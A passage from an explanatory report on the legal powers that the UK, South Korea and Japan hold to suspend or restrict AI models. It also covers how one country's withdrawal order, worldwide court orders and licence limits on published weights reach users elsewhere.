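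The broadest British power is in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Ministers can make temporary regulations that forbid specified activities if an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare or security is happening or about to happen. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers could in principle forbid a company to run a model that attackers were about to use to shut down the power grid, but they would have to show that existing laws were inadequate or too slow. The government didn't use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic, and a worrying test result alone would probably not justify it.

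**South Korea**'s AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers to assess and reduce risks and monitor for incidents if their systems reach 10^26 operations of training compute and meet some further criteria. The science ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it.

The order requires a developer to correct a violation, so a developer that has met all its duties has nothing to correct, however dangerous its model is. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The older emergency power to shut down a service has a more useful trigger, but it requires imminent danger to people's lives or bodies. Neither power would clearly have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

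**Japan's** AI law, passed in May 2025, lets the government investigate misuse of AI and give companies guidance and advice. Companies must cooperate, but the law sets no penalties and gives the government no power to suspend a model. Japan's privacy regulator can issue binding orders under a separate law. In June 2023 it warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive personal data for training without consent, but did not restrict ChatGPT.

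If one of these three governments wanted a foreign frontier model switched off tomorrow, it would probably have to ask the company or the company's home government.

### When one country's order affects others

An order binds a company in one country, but the company then decides where else to withdraw the model. That decision depends mainly on whether it can separate the users the order covers from everyone else. OpenAI could block Italy in 2023 because an internet address usually shows which country a user is in. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans in June 2026, so it withdrew Fable 5 everywhere to comply with a US order. Users in other countries had no vote for the government that issued the order and little chance of challenging it in court.

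Whether a fix reaches users in other countries also depends on the type of fix. If a company retrains a model to remove a flaw, it will usually give everyone the new version, because running two versions costs more. If it only adds a filter or an age check, it can limit the change to one country, as SpaceXAI did with some of Grok's restrictions in Britain.

Withdrawing a model from one country protects people best when the danger is to the model's own users, as with a chatbot that encourages self-harm. It does much less against cyberattacks. If Korea blocked a model that wrote attack code, someone in Brazil could still use it to attack a Korean hospital. The government of the country most at risk may therefore need the company to withdraw the model worldwide.

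Courts sometimes issue orders that apply worldwide, but other countries need not enforce them. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order for Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Later that year an American judge blocked its enforcement in the United States. American courts could also block a worldwide order against an American model, especially if the developer argued that the order restricted speech in the United States.

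A developer can also use its licence to try to keep published weights out of one region. In September 2024 Meta refused to license the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 models to people and companies based in the EU, citing uncertainty about European rules. Law-abiding companies had reason to comply, but the files were the same everywhere, and anyone in Europe could get a copy from someone elsewhere.
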